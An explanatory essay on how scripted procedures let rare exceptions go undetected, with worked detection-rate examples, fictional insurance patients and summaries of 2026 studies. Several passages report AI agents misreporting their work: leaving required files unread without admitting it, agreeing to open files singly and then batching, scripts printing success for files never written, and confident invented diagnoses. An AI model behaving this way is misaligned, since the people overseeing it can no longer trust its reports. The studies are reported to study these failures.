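# How rare cases escape review when a fixed procedure replaces case-by-case judgement

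## What changes when a fixed procedure takes over

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run code and act on the results. Suppose an insurer gives an agent 100,000 claims and asks it to mark each one for payment or refusal. The agent can read each claim and decide it individually, or it can look at a few dozen, write a script (a short program) that applies the insurer's rules, and run the script on all 100,000 in seconds. Organisations faced the same choice long before AI. A lender, for instance, could have a clerk read each loan application or use a scorecard with a cut-off.

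Developers build for both case-by-case judgement and fixed procedures. *LCM* (2026) describes a system for working through datasets too large for a model to take in at once. One of its tools sends each item in a file to its own model call, sixteen at a time by default, and another gives each item its own agent. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP*, on connecting agents to outside data, instead recommends that an agent filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet in code, so that only five rows reach the model. Cost is a large part of the reason, since the bill for a model grows with the text it reads.

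In case-by-case judgement, a person or an AI model reads each case and may respond to anything in it. A fixed procedure is a script, rule, threshold or checklist set in advance and applied the same way to every case. The two differ in what can affect the outcome. Someone reading an insurance claim may stop at a note in the margin that the claimant died in March. A script that uses only four fields of the record gives the same result with or without the note.

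Most cases lose nothing when a fixed procedure takes over. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) compared the output of data-cleaning scripts from five language models with that of a handwritten script. Most of the models produced code that ran immediately and was more than 99% accurate. The tutorial still calls systematic comparison with reference output necessary to find subtle discrepancies. Someone with 100,000 new claims can't make that comparison, because they have no reference output.

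### Unusual inputs and exceptions

An unusual input is a case unlike most of those used to build or test the procedure. An exception is a case for which the procedure's normal result is wrong. For example, if a pension supplement goes to everyone over 80, an applicant aged 109 is an unusual input, since she may be the only one of that age on file, but she is not an exception, because the rule still gives the right result for her.

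The reverse also happens. Someone withdraws a clause in a policy document by striking it through, and the software that converts the document to plain text for an AI model drops the line and keeps the words. The clause now looks like every other clause, and applying it is a mistake. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) scanned 6,462 policy and procedural documents in Word format and found manual strikethrough in 35 and tracked changes in 40. Red or highlighted text on a sentence stating an obligation was much more common, at 10.3% of documents. (A scan of formatting cannot show how many of these marks change what a reader ought to do.)

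Many cases are both unusual and exceptions. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted such records in ordinary tables, including a resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute and a taxi ride that ends before it starts. They then asked language models questions that a naive calculation would get wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a tool for running code, correctly answered every question on the clean tables but 41.1% of those on the tables with logical contradictions. Code let the models apply generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong.

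Reading the tables directly worked less well than scripting. The same model without code did worse on both measures, at 83.0% and 32.1%, and models that read directly scored close to zero on the largest tables. The models are old, and in both set-ups the model had the whole table, so the comparison didn't test a script written after looking at only a few rows. But the results suggest that some exceptions are hard to spot with either method.

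### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure is an error that stops the procedure or raises an alarm. A silent failure is a wrong result that looks normal and raises no alarm. Pandey and Singh (2026) make this distinction in *FailureAtlas*, which covers software that routes requests between applications and AI providers. In one of their cases, two processes handle the same conversation at once. Each reads the history, adds a turn and writes the history back, so the later write erases the earlier turn. The server reports success every time. Pandey and Singh argue that loud failures get fixed within hours or days because monitoring catches them, while silent ones persist because nobody notices them. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it is more useful for understanding how silent failures happen than for estimating how common they are.

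When a script mishandles an exceptional case, the failure is usually silent because the script still runs without an error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database query that runs normally and gives the user a plausible number, but leaves out a required exclusion filter.

Models that read the data themselves have this problem too. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents faulty tool responses, and all five scored lowest when the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, faults that came without an error code. The agent with the best overall score got 29 out of 40 on these faults. When asked for India's current population, three of the five treated a planted 2011 census figure as current.

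### Four chances to find an exception

Once a procedure has silently decided an exception wrongly, there are four ways in which somebody may still find it:

- The procedure flags the case and a reviewer recognises what is wrong with it.
- A person watching the process notices that something is off.
- An audit happens to draw the case.
- Someone complains.

A flag is a signal that sends a case from the procedure to a person or a model for review. Designers tend to write flags for things that look odd, such as a value out of range or an empty field, so the 109-year-old goes to review but the struck-out clause does not. Flags can work very well for the kinds of fault that designers have foreseen. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a script misread three data files that had no header row, and merging them inflated the table 260-fold. The code raised no error, but a simple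 rule that flags any step multiplying the rows by more than five caught the problem without calling a model.

A fixed procedure also catches only the failures its designers foresaw. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a detector that found all 50 silent failures planted in the work of an AI agent extracting values from datasheets. It also reports that this result was true by construction, since the planted faults withheld exactly the tools whose use the rules check. An agent that used all its tools on the wrong document would pass. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a production agent system through 22 incidents and counted at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed but never reached a human in usable form. These failures continued at a roughly constant rate as defences were added, in new forms each time.

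The flagging machinery can itself fail silently. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, an automatic check that software must pass before it ships, which finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass although neither of its two false-positive checks had run. Those checks produced no result because a datastore was not ready. The gate followed its rule as written, which was to count failures among the checks that produced a result and to pass if there were none.

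A reviewer who examines a case may still wrongly approve it. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) reports nine outputs from two data-analysis agents that a human reviewer passed, then reclassified as failures after an automated check flagged them. Five were database queries with a filter that was valid but wrong. In these cases, the automated check, a model given a scoring guide and the full query text, did better than the reviewer.

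An exception that the procedure doesn't flag can still be caught. Someone watching the totals may notice that they look strange, though experiments on monitoring give reasons to doubt this. An audit checks a sample of the cases that the procedure has already passed, but if the sample is a random 1%, an exception is no more likely to be picked than any other case. The person affected can also complain, but only if they notice the result, realise that it is wrong and take the trouble to report it.

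### A worked example

These invented numbers show how the chances combine. A script decides 100,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. It flags 30% of those 20 exceptions, and reviewers recognise 70% of the ones they see. Nobody watches the run closely enough to notice any others. Auditors then check 1% of the passed cases and recognise any exception they draw, and 10% of the exceptions still left lead to a complaint.

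| Chance of detection | Assumed rate | Exceptions found | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and reviewer | 30% flagged, 70% of those recognised | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Person watching | 0% | 0 | 15.8 |
| Audit | 1% | 0.16 | 15.6 |
| Complaint | 10% | 1.6 | 14.1 |

In one line:

$$20 \times (1 - 0.30 \times 0.70) \times (1 - 0.01) \times (1 - 0.10) \approx 14.1$$

About 14 of the 20 are therefore never discovered. The script is right in 99.98% of cases throughout, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

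Some of the numbers matter much more than others. Doubling the audit to 2% means checking another thousand cases, and it finds one extra exception in about every seven runs of this size. Perfect reviewers would reduce the 14 to about 12.5. Doubling the share of exceptions flagged, to 60%, would reduce it to about 10. In practice, a more sensitive flag would probably also send many more ordinary cases to review, which the example leaves out.

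If a model reads all 100,000 cases and recognises 80% of the exceptions, it finds 16 and misses 4. But if it also flags 2% of the ordinary cases, it raises about 2,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 126 is real. Someone then has to sort the alarms. If the same reviewers do this, and recognise 70% of the exceptions they see, they keep about 11 of the 16, and the number missed rises from 4 to about 9. Finding 11 exceptions is still better than the four found through the script's flags, but it requires about 2,000 extra reviews.

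The guess of 80% is plausible for a model that actually reads the case. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, with one to four planted defects in each set. The agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to see it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. But in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread, and in most of those runs they did not admit it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their five tasks demanding and warn against applying the rates to agent work in general.

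In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open files one at a time, without scripts. None of the six models complied under the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction all ten times, then issued a batch call each time. Removing the tools that allowed batching raised compliance to about 75%. The study has a single author and tested models that are now well out of date, so the 0% should carry little weight for current ones. Still, anyone who relies on a model having read every case should check the log of what it opened, because the model's own report is poor evidence.

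### When the chances are not independent

The example multiplies the rates, which assumes that the stages are independent, so that an exception missed at one stage has the usual chance of being found at the next. This assumption is often wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 20 exceptions look odd and 10 look ordinary, and that all the flags and complaints fall on the odd-looking ones while every total stays the same. About 14 exceptions still go unfound, but nearly 10 of them are now ordinary-looking, compared with 7 if the stages were independent. Further checks for oddness, however many, would leave those ordinary-looking exceptions unfound.

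The people in the system are a second source of dependence. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators of industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, weighted towards abnormal conditions. The operator also loses the routine work that kept their skills and knowledge fresh. When the operator has to step in, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job calls for more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice.

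Bainbridge makes a similar argument about monitoring. People cannot keep paying attention to a source on which very little happens, so designers add an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators also monitor an automatic system poorly if it has run acceptably for a long time. In the worked example, this means a watcher becomes less likely to notice a problem as the script's record improves. She advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

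Not all of this applies to reviewing insurance claims. Bainbridge's operators had to act within seconds or minutes, and much of her argument concerns manual control under that pressure, whereas a claims reviewer can usually take an afternoon. Her point about knowledge applies better, because a reviewer who sees only flagged claims gradually becomes less familiar with ordinary ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to people who supervise AI agents. It adds what it calls approval fatigue, in which users who must keep approving an agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. This position paper describes the evidence on agents specifically as still emerging.

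Bainbridge allowed an exception where alarms are frequent, because operators there get plenty of practice at handling trouble in their normal work. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may require the most spending on training people to do it.

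## How a model's judgement is turned into code, and what is lost

An agent that writes a script for 100,000 claims must decide in advance how the script will handle claims nobody has read. Some developers now build whole systems around this step. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe one in which a language model writes a program once, and the program then handles every case with no model deciding what happens next. Several of these researchers work for XY.AI Labs, which builds the system, so the favourable results come from an interested party.

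### From specification to running code

The process begins with a specification, a structured text file in which someone sets out the inputs, the steps and the rule for each step. The system selects templates that already deal with routine matters such as database connections and retries. A model then writes only the logic particular to the job, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The code has to pass four checks before it goes into use:

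1. Security scanners look for known kinds of vulnerability and for exposed passwords.
2. A parser and a type checker confirm that the code is well formed.
3. The code runs on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. Its outputs have to match known correct answers often enough to reach a threshold set for the task.

If the code fails a check, the model receives the error and writes a new version. Code that passes all four checks runs the same way on every case. It may still call a model for a narrow purpose, such as pulling a few facts out of a doctor's note, but the code determines when that call happens and what form the answer must take.

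The financial incentive is strong. Writing the code used 9,600 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill for models), while having a model handle a transaction directly used 552. The code therefore pays for itself after about 17 transactions:

$$9{,}600 \div 552 \approx 17.4$$

Trooskens and colleagues estimate that handling a million transactions a month would cost a total of $555 with the code and $22,000 with a model call for each transaction. Both totals include $500 for infrastructure. If model calls cost a tenth of the assumed price, calling the model every time would still be about five times as expensive. But the estimate leaves out the work of writing the specification and whatever the organisation pays for wrong decisions.

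The approach was tested on two tasks. In the first, the system had to turn 400 requests in ordinary language into calls to the right function with the right parameters, and it completed 384. For the other 16, the model wrote code that ran without errors but gave wrong values. The accuracy check caught all 16 before deployment, which was possible because the benchmark supplies a correct answer for every request.

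The second task was to extract information from 5,680 invoices that came from hundreds of vendors and had poor text recognition. A version that used fixed text patterns instead of a model got 20.3% of the key fields right, against 80.0% for a model that read each invoice. Trooskens and colleagues describe this as an 80-point gap, but the figures in their table differ by 59.7 points. The patterns did worst on currency amounts (9.2%) and customer names (10.1%), where the right answer depends on the surrounding text.

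In another version, code controlled the sequence of steps and called a model to extract each field. This version matched direct reading on key fields (80.0%) and did better on line items (80.4% against 74.5%), in less than half the median time. Trooskens and colleagues recommend using code alone only when every step of a job has a well-defined answer.

### Four patients

*Compiled AI* includes a short code listing that lets readers trace individual cases. It concerns prior authorisation, the approval that a US health insurer requires before it pays for certain treatments, in this case a GLP-1 drug. Doctors prescribe this class of drugs for type 2 diabetes and obesity. The listing is an illustration, and a deployed version would probably contain more checks.

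First, a model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, their A1C (a measure of average blood sugar), their body mass index or BMI, and whether a required earlier treatment, usually a cheaper one, has already failed. Code then applies three rules:

- If the patient has type 2 diabetes, approve.
- If not, but the BMI is 30 or more and the earlier treatment has failed, approve.
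- Otherwise, deny.

The code also sends the case to a person if the A1C is below 3 or above 20. The listing contains no other condition that sends a case to a person.

The patients below are fictional. Each is an exception because the insurer would want a different result if it knew what was in the patient's chart.

| Invented patient | What the code receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A has type 2 diabetes, and had confirmed pancreatitis while taking this same drug last year | Diabetes: yes | Approved |
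| B has a BMI of 36 and has never taken the cheaper drug, because her kidney disease rules it out | Diabetes: no. BMI: 36. Earlier treatment failed: no | Denied |
| C has a BMI of 42 and the cheaper drug has failed, but the model misreads the BMI as 24 | Diabetes: no. BMI: 24. Earlier treatment failed: yes | Denied |
| D has type 2 diabetes, but the page with the diagnosis and the blood tests went missing when the clinic faxed the chart | Diabetes: no. A1C: missing. BMI: 33. Earlier treatment failed: no | Denied |

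Patient A's problem arises before any rule applies. The schema, the list of fields the model must fill in, has no field for pancreatitis. Even if the model reads the chart perfectly and returns four correct values, the code never receives the one fact that should have stopped the approval, so a better rule later in the code could not catch it.

The code starts with the decision set to "denied" and changes it only if one of the approval rules applies. None applies to Patient B, so the denial stands. People who clearly don't qualify and people whose situation the author of the rules never considered get the same decision and the same stated reason, that they do not meet the criteria. The log in the listing records only the decision and the version of the rules, so someone reading it later could not tell the two groups apart. A default of "approved" would have the opposite fault, since the insurer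 would pay for everyone whose situation the author had not considered.

The specification requires a BMI between 10 and 100. This range check would catch a misreading of 420 or 4.2, but not Patient C's 24, which is an ordinary BMI. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that checking the form of a model's answer does not reveal a well-formed answer that is wrong, so somebody has to monitor the results.

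The printed code does not check whether the BMI is plausible. It checks the A1C instead, which plays no part in the decision. A BMI misread as 420 would count as more than 30 and help the patient get approved, while an implausible A1C would send a case to a person unnecessarily. It isn't clear whether a model dropped the BMI check or the authors simplified the example for print. Either way, someone who read only the specification would wrongly believe that the code included the check.

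The code skips the range check for patient D because it tests the A1C only when there is one. Somebody handling the chart might have asked the clinic for the missing page. Python, the language of the listing, treats a missing value as false, so a blank diagnosis field would count as "no diabetes". It also treats zero as false, so an A1C of zero, which is impossible in a living patient, would skip the check as well. But if the code tried to compare a missing BMI with 30, Python would raise an error. A missing value can therefore go unnoticed in one field and cause an error in another, and probably nobody chose which fields would behave which way.

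### What known answers can reveal

The accuracy check would find the mistake about patient B only if the test charts included someone like her. Suppose that one applicant in 5,000 can't take the cheaper drug for medical reasons, and that the developers test the code on 200 charts drawn at random. The chance that the test set contains no such applicant is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{200} \approx 0.96$$

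With 5,000 test charts, the chance is still 37%.

Even if patient B is in the test set, the code can wrongly deny her and still pass. If the threshold is 95%, it may get ten of the 200 charts wrong, and a single wrong denial leaves it at 99.5%. If someone produced the known answers by applying the written rules, the expected answer for patient B is "denied", and the test counts her denial as correct. The test then measures whether the code agrees with the specification. Trooskens and colleagues list the quality of the specification as a limitation and say that users often have to refine it repeatedly.

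Instead of relying on random charts, developers can write a test for a missing page, or for a patient who cannot take the cheaper drug. Such tests are useful and take little effort, but they only cover exceptions that somebody has already thought of, and a developer who had thought of patient B could have written a rule for her.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined why code written by language models can be incorrect even though it passes verification. It manually compared 212 generated changes with the human-written versions and found several kinds of fault. One was the partial fix, in which the model corrected only some of the places in a function that needed correcting. A test that exercises only the corrected places will pass.

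### Code that hides its own errors

Cases that a rule gets wrong can also disappear because of how the code handles errors. A program can catch an error and continue running. If it catches every kind of error and then substitutes a default value or reports success, it hides failures that would otherwise have been obvious. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that is supposed to save data. If saving fails, the function writes a warning to a log but still returns "ok", the same value it returns when saving works.

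Parris built a scanner for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI tools and 955 files from human authors, matched by programming language and size. The scanner found 0.435 serious patterns per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group. Most of the clear difference was in error handling, with 263 findings in the AI group and 185 in the human group. The counts for fallback values were practically the same, at 33 and 35. The study therefore offers some evidence that generated code catches errors too broadly, but no evidence that it relies on fallback values more than human code does.

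Even the evidence on error handling is fairly weak. Parris is the only author and designed the scanner, which flags patterns that are sometimes deliberate. The two groups of files came from different projects and were not matched by what the software was for. In an earlier comparison of 300 files per group, the Python files showed no real difference. Parris suggests that training causes the habit, because human raters penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong result. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing a model before and after such training, which Parris leaves to future work.

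Studies of data analysis provide more direct evidence that generated code fails silently, though they don't single out error handling as the cause. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. The sample contains only failed runs, so it shows what failures usually look like, not how often they occur. In one example, a script combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows with a match in both. The join ran without an error but dropped a whole year of data. The row-growth rule in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* would not catch missing rows.

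How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had freely downloadable models write scripts to prepare data from a long-running survey. The weakest, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. But its script gave a set of people with no recorded income the code 1 instead of −1. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed this error. Data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right coefficients in all six regressions the study re-ran.

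Sometimes the next step exposes a false report of success. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes generated scripts that loaded and analysed a dataset, printed a success message and, in some cases, gave the location of a new file that they had never written. The next component then failed when it tried to open the file. If an older file with the same name had been there, the component would probably have used it and continued.

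Checks can hide errors too. In the production system that *When Errors Become Narratives* followed, 67 checks had their code stored under a field name that the program did not read. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each of them and recorded a pass. Like the release gate in *Silent Success*, the summary of the checks counted only outright failures, so the audit could report that everything was in order even when a check had crashed. The team discovered the 67 empty checks only when it deliberately broke something to test a new check, and the new check passed anyway. Running a known bad case through a check is quick and shows whether the check can catch it, which months of passes do not show.

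### Stopping, and leaving the answer open

A program that receives input it has no rule for can stop or carry on. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research databases by sending queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the databases ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the whole collection, up to 691 times too large, with no warning. The other five rejected the unknown name with an error, which alerts the user to the mistake.

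Dip and colleagues then tested what AI agents do when there is evidence that a count is wrong. They set up a catalogue of 400 records and made its server silently mishandle queries, for instance by ignoring a filter. To detect the fault, their software sends extra queries and checks whether the counts add up. The number of female mice plus the number of mice that are not female, for example, has to equal the number of mice:

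$$N(\text{mouse and female}) + N(\text{mouse and not female}) = N(\text{mouse})$$

If the server ignores the condition on sex, all three counts are the same and the sum fails. Dip and colleagues compared several responses to a failed sum, averaging over seven open models:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
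| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and allow the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the suspect count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone had almost no effect on the answers. The agents became less confident, and many mentioned the warning, but they usually still gave the wrong number. Permission to leave the question open made a large difference on average, though the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. A general instruction to be cautious, with no check behind it, left 73.3% of answers wrong. An "undetermined" option is therefore of little use unless the procedure gives a reason to choose it. When code withheld the number, results varied far less between models. Newer models needed this protection too, as withholding the number cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% across three versions of GPT-5.6.

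The full system gives fewer wrong answers but leaves some questions unanswered. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, it answered 67% of them, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% for an unprotected agent. It also works only for faults that break the sum. On new kinds of fault, the code-based checks reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

The prior-authorisation code could use the same ideas. Patient D would come out as undetermined if the diabetes field allowed "not stated" as well as yes and no, and if the code denied a request only when the chart showed that the patient did not qualify. Patient B would too, if the treatment field distinguished "tried it without success" from "never tried it". For patient C, the code could compare the BMI with one calculated from the height and weight in the chart, and stop if the two disagreed. Patient A's case needs an open field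 where the model can report anything else that might affect the decision, and someone has to read it.

Telling the model that writes the code to be more careful is less promising. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents and found that they took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the set-up. These included guards and fallbacks against failures that the project's own files ruled out. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, this behaviour lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether the extra code hid errors, but a general request for caution could plausibly produce more fallbacks, including some that conceal failures. It seems safer to specify which inputs should stop the program and what should happen to the case afterwards.

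### Keeping a model inside the steps

Some designs keep the fixed sequence and call a model wherever a step needs interpretation. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turns an expert's procedure into code that determines the order of the steps and every branch. The model works inside particular steps, for example reading an error log or proposing a cause, and cannot change the route. The two production workflows reported in the paper call the model only twice per incident, so Trooskens and colleagues somewhat overstate its role when they describe this design as keeping a model in every per-step decision.

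One of those workflows sorts crash reports from an Android app with tens of millions of daily users. If the code cannot match a crash to a place in the app's source, it sends the report to a person instead of letting the model guess which team is responsible. If nobody has written a procedure for that type of crash, the run ends with the outcome "no interceptor found". Another stop blocks a report when no suspect code change is found. Qiu and colleagues credit this stop and the one for unmatched crashes with reducing false-positive tickets from about 30% to 8%. When they removed individual stops in controlled runs, the model again gave confident but baseless answers. In the other workflow, which diagnoses memory failures on servers, the model received an empty file and invented a memory leak.

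The ticket figures come from a company's own operations and compare periods before and after a large change, so the stops may not account for all of the improvement. The figures also count only bad tickets, not crashes that should have produced a ticket and did not. Of roughly 3,000 groups of crashes a day, about 800 pass an initial threshold and enter the workflow. An important crash among the other 2,200 would never reach any of these safeguards.

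Qiu and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, on a benchmark of 1,000 travel-planning tasks. The plans had to follow common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The team's system broke these rules 11 times in total, while the best rival, which relied on several cooperating models, broke them 275 times. Even when the rivals' instructions included the same rules, the best of them averaged a score of 24.5 on a 100-task subset, against 37.2 for the system that enforced the rules in code.

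But the coded system broke more of the explicit requirements in users' requests than its rival, 336 compared with 265. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to their code's focus on the implicit rules and say extra checks would fix it. So the code was very reliable on the rules written into it and slightly worse than a model on the rest. Only 35.56% of its plans satisfied every constraint, though that was still about twice the rival's 18.00%.

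Code can also ensure that a model is called on every case. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often left required files unopened and did not say so. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a program goes through the items one by one and calls a model on each. If a call fails, the program can try again or record the item as unreviewed, so that no item is skipped without a record. The model may still miss what matters in a file, and its reply can still lose information if the format is as narrow as the one for patient A.

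Qi and colleagues also let a model write new functions, which become permanent parts of the program once they pass the tests of whoever called for them. From then on, the function runs the same way every time. If the tests contained nobody like patient B, the program will treat every future patient B in the same wrong way. (Some organisations go further and promote an agent's behaviour to fixed code after a series of clean runs.)

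It is hard to say how much work suits these designs. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. According to that analysis, a program could do 81% of the tasks with no model during the run, and the other 19% needed a model only to interpret text, for example to summarise product reviews. None of the tasks required following instructions found along the way, such as a request in an email from your boss.

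Benchmark tasks have a clear goal written down beforehand, so the zero probably doesn't carry over to a claims department, where someone may write in to ask for something the workflow doesn't offer. *Blueprint First, Model Second* offers some evidence about real procedures. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with an AI agent, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the rest needed a kind of step that the system did not yet have. In others, the organisation's rules contradicted each other, and the rules' owner had to resolve the conflict before anyone could write the code.

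All these remedies produce cases that the code does not decide. If 2% of the million monthly transactions in the cost estimate were undetermined, people would need almost 1,700 hours a month to deal with them at five minutes each. A model could read the same 20,000 cases for about $430 at the prices Trooskens and colleagues assume, which would preserve nearly all of the saving. Without the open field and the BMI calculation, though, the code would not mark patients A and C as undetermined, because every value it received for them was plausible.

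## How a case gets sent to a person

A person still has to decide any case the code marks as undetermined, and needs a reason to look at a case the code has decided wrongly. Both kinds of case normally reach a reviewer only through a trigger, a condition that makes the procedure flag the case.

### What sets off a review

The simplest trigger is a hard rule, a condition set beforehand, such as a claim above $10,000 or an empty field. The rule can list either the cases to review or the cases to let through, and the choice makes a large difference for cases nobody foresaw. The prior-authorisation code passes everything except an A1C outside a set range, so an unforeseen case goes through. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for software changes written by AI agents that lists what to let through instead. A change skips human review only if every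 file it touches is on a list of documentation files and it passes some automatic checks. An unforeseen change probably touches a file that isn't on the list, so a person sees it, but this kind of rule also leads to more reviews.

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person if the result's estimated chance of being right is too low. The estimate usually comes from the model that produced the result. A detector of unfamiliar input instead measures how much the case differs from those used to build the procedure, whatever the result. Some organisations review every case with a particular outcome, such as every denial, because they consider a wrong denial worse than a wrong approval. This requires no estimate, but wrong approvals then get no review.

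The four fictional patients in the prior-authorisation example show how much the choice matters. Patient A was approved despite an earlier bad reaction to the drug, and the other three were wrongly denied.

| Trigger | A: earlier pancreatitis | B: can't take the cheaper drug | C: BMI misread as 24 | D: missing page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1C out of range (the printed rule) | No | No | No | No |
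| Any empty field | No | No | No | Yes |
| Low confidence in a field | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Unfamiliar combination of fields | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Any denial | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Patient C might look unfamiliar because few people with an ordinary BMI and no diabetes have already tried a cheaper weight-loss drug. Reviewing denials does best, but partly because three of the four invented mistakes are denials. It is also expensive, since an insurer that denies 30% of 100,000 requests has to pay for 30,000 reviews.

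No trigger in the table sends patient A's case to a person, though a detector that examined the whole chart instead of only the four fields might pick up the pancreatitis.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the automatic result is wrong, $C$ the cost of an error that nobody catches, and $r$ the cost of a review. Letting the result stand costs $pC$ on average. A review costs $r$, if the reviewer always reaches the right answer. It is therefore worth sending the case to a person when

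$$pC > r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{r}{C}$$

This is a version of the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow considered machines that sort patterns into classes but can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. Under his rule, the machine rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. If the machine has the true probabilities, no other rule gives fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

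Suppose a review costs $5 and an undetected error costs $2,000. The threshold is then

$$\frac{5}{2{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

A case with a 1% chance of error goes to a person, since letting it stand would cost $20 on average. Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch 70%, a review prevents only 70% of the expected loss, and the threshold for sending a case to a person rises to about a 0.36% chance of error.

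Now suppose an exception has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the procedure estimates 0.1%. Letting it stand costs $800 on average, so a $5 review would be well worth it. But the procedure uses its estimate to calculate an expected loss of $2, so it never sends the case. Lowering the threshold to just under 0.1% would send it, along with every other case with the same or a higher estimate. If most of the 100,000 cases are in that range, people end up reviewing most of them, which is the work the script was supposed to save.

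### Errors made with confidence

An estimate can be this wrong for one case and still be right on average. Suppose 10,000 applicants get an estimate of 0.1% and the procedure decides 10 of them wrongly. The estimates are then perfectly calibrated, which means that errors occur exactly as often as predicted. But imagine that ten of these applicants have something unusual in their charts, and that the procedure gets four of those ten wrong. The other 9,990 applicants account for the remaining six errors:

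$$\frac{4}{10} = 40\% \qquad \frac{6}{9{,}990} \approx 0.06\% \qquad \frac{4 + 6}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

Checking whether the estimates match the overall error rate would not reveal the group of ten. Chow's rule is optimal given the true probability for each case, but the procedure has only an average over cases it cannot distinguish.

A confidence threshold can send a case to a person when the model is unsure. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) call these cases "known unknowns" in *Beat the Machine*. They call cases where the model is confident but wrong "unknown unknowns", and a confidence threshold doesn't catch them. Ordinary testing tends to miss them too, because they are rare and because people who look for mistakes usually start with the cases where the model was unsure.

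The three researchers built a game in which people searched for inputs that would fool a model, such as one that identified web pages unsuitable for advertisers. The reward grew with the size of the model's error, so players earned the most for finding confident mistakes. They found more errors than standard testing did, and many more confident ones. The errors also tended to belong to coherent types of case that the model had missed completely. A fixed procedure will repeat the same mistake on every case of that type, but finding one error can lead to many others. The game can't show how common the errors are in normal use, since players search for them deliberately.

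### Inputs unlike the earlier ones

A detector of unfamiliar input could in principle catch a confident error, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answer. One common design measures the distance between a new case and the most similar cases in the training data. Another fits a statistical model to the training data and flags cases that the statistical model rates as improbable.

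The second design can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of model on photographs of subjects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which had not been in the training data, than to the familiar photographs. A detector that flagged improbable images would have let nearly all of the unfamiliar ones through. Researchers have since developed better detectors, but the result shows that a measure of familiarity needs testing on inputs known to be unfamiliar.

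Even a perfect detector would only find unusual inputs, which aren't necessarily exceptions. It would flag the 109-year-old pension applicant but miss the policy clause that lost its strikethrough, unless it examined the document before conversion.

### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule assumes that a review always costs the same and always settles the matter. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced an approach called learning to defer. The system learns from past cases that include the human's decision as well as the right answer, so it can take account of where the human does better or worse. If $p_m$ is the machine's probability of error on a case and $p_h$ the reviewer's, deferral is worthwhile when

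$$(p_m - p_h)\,C > r$$

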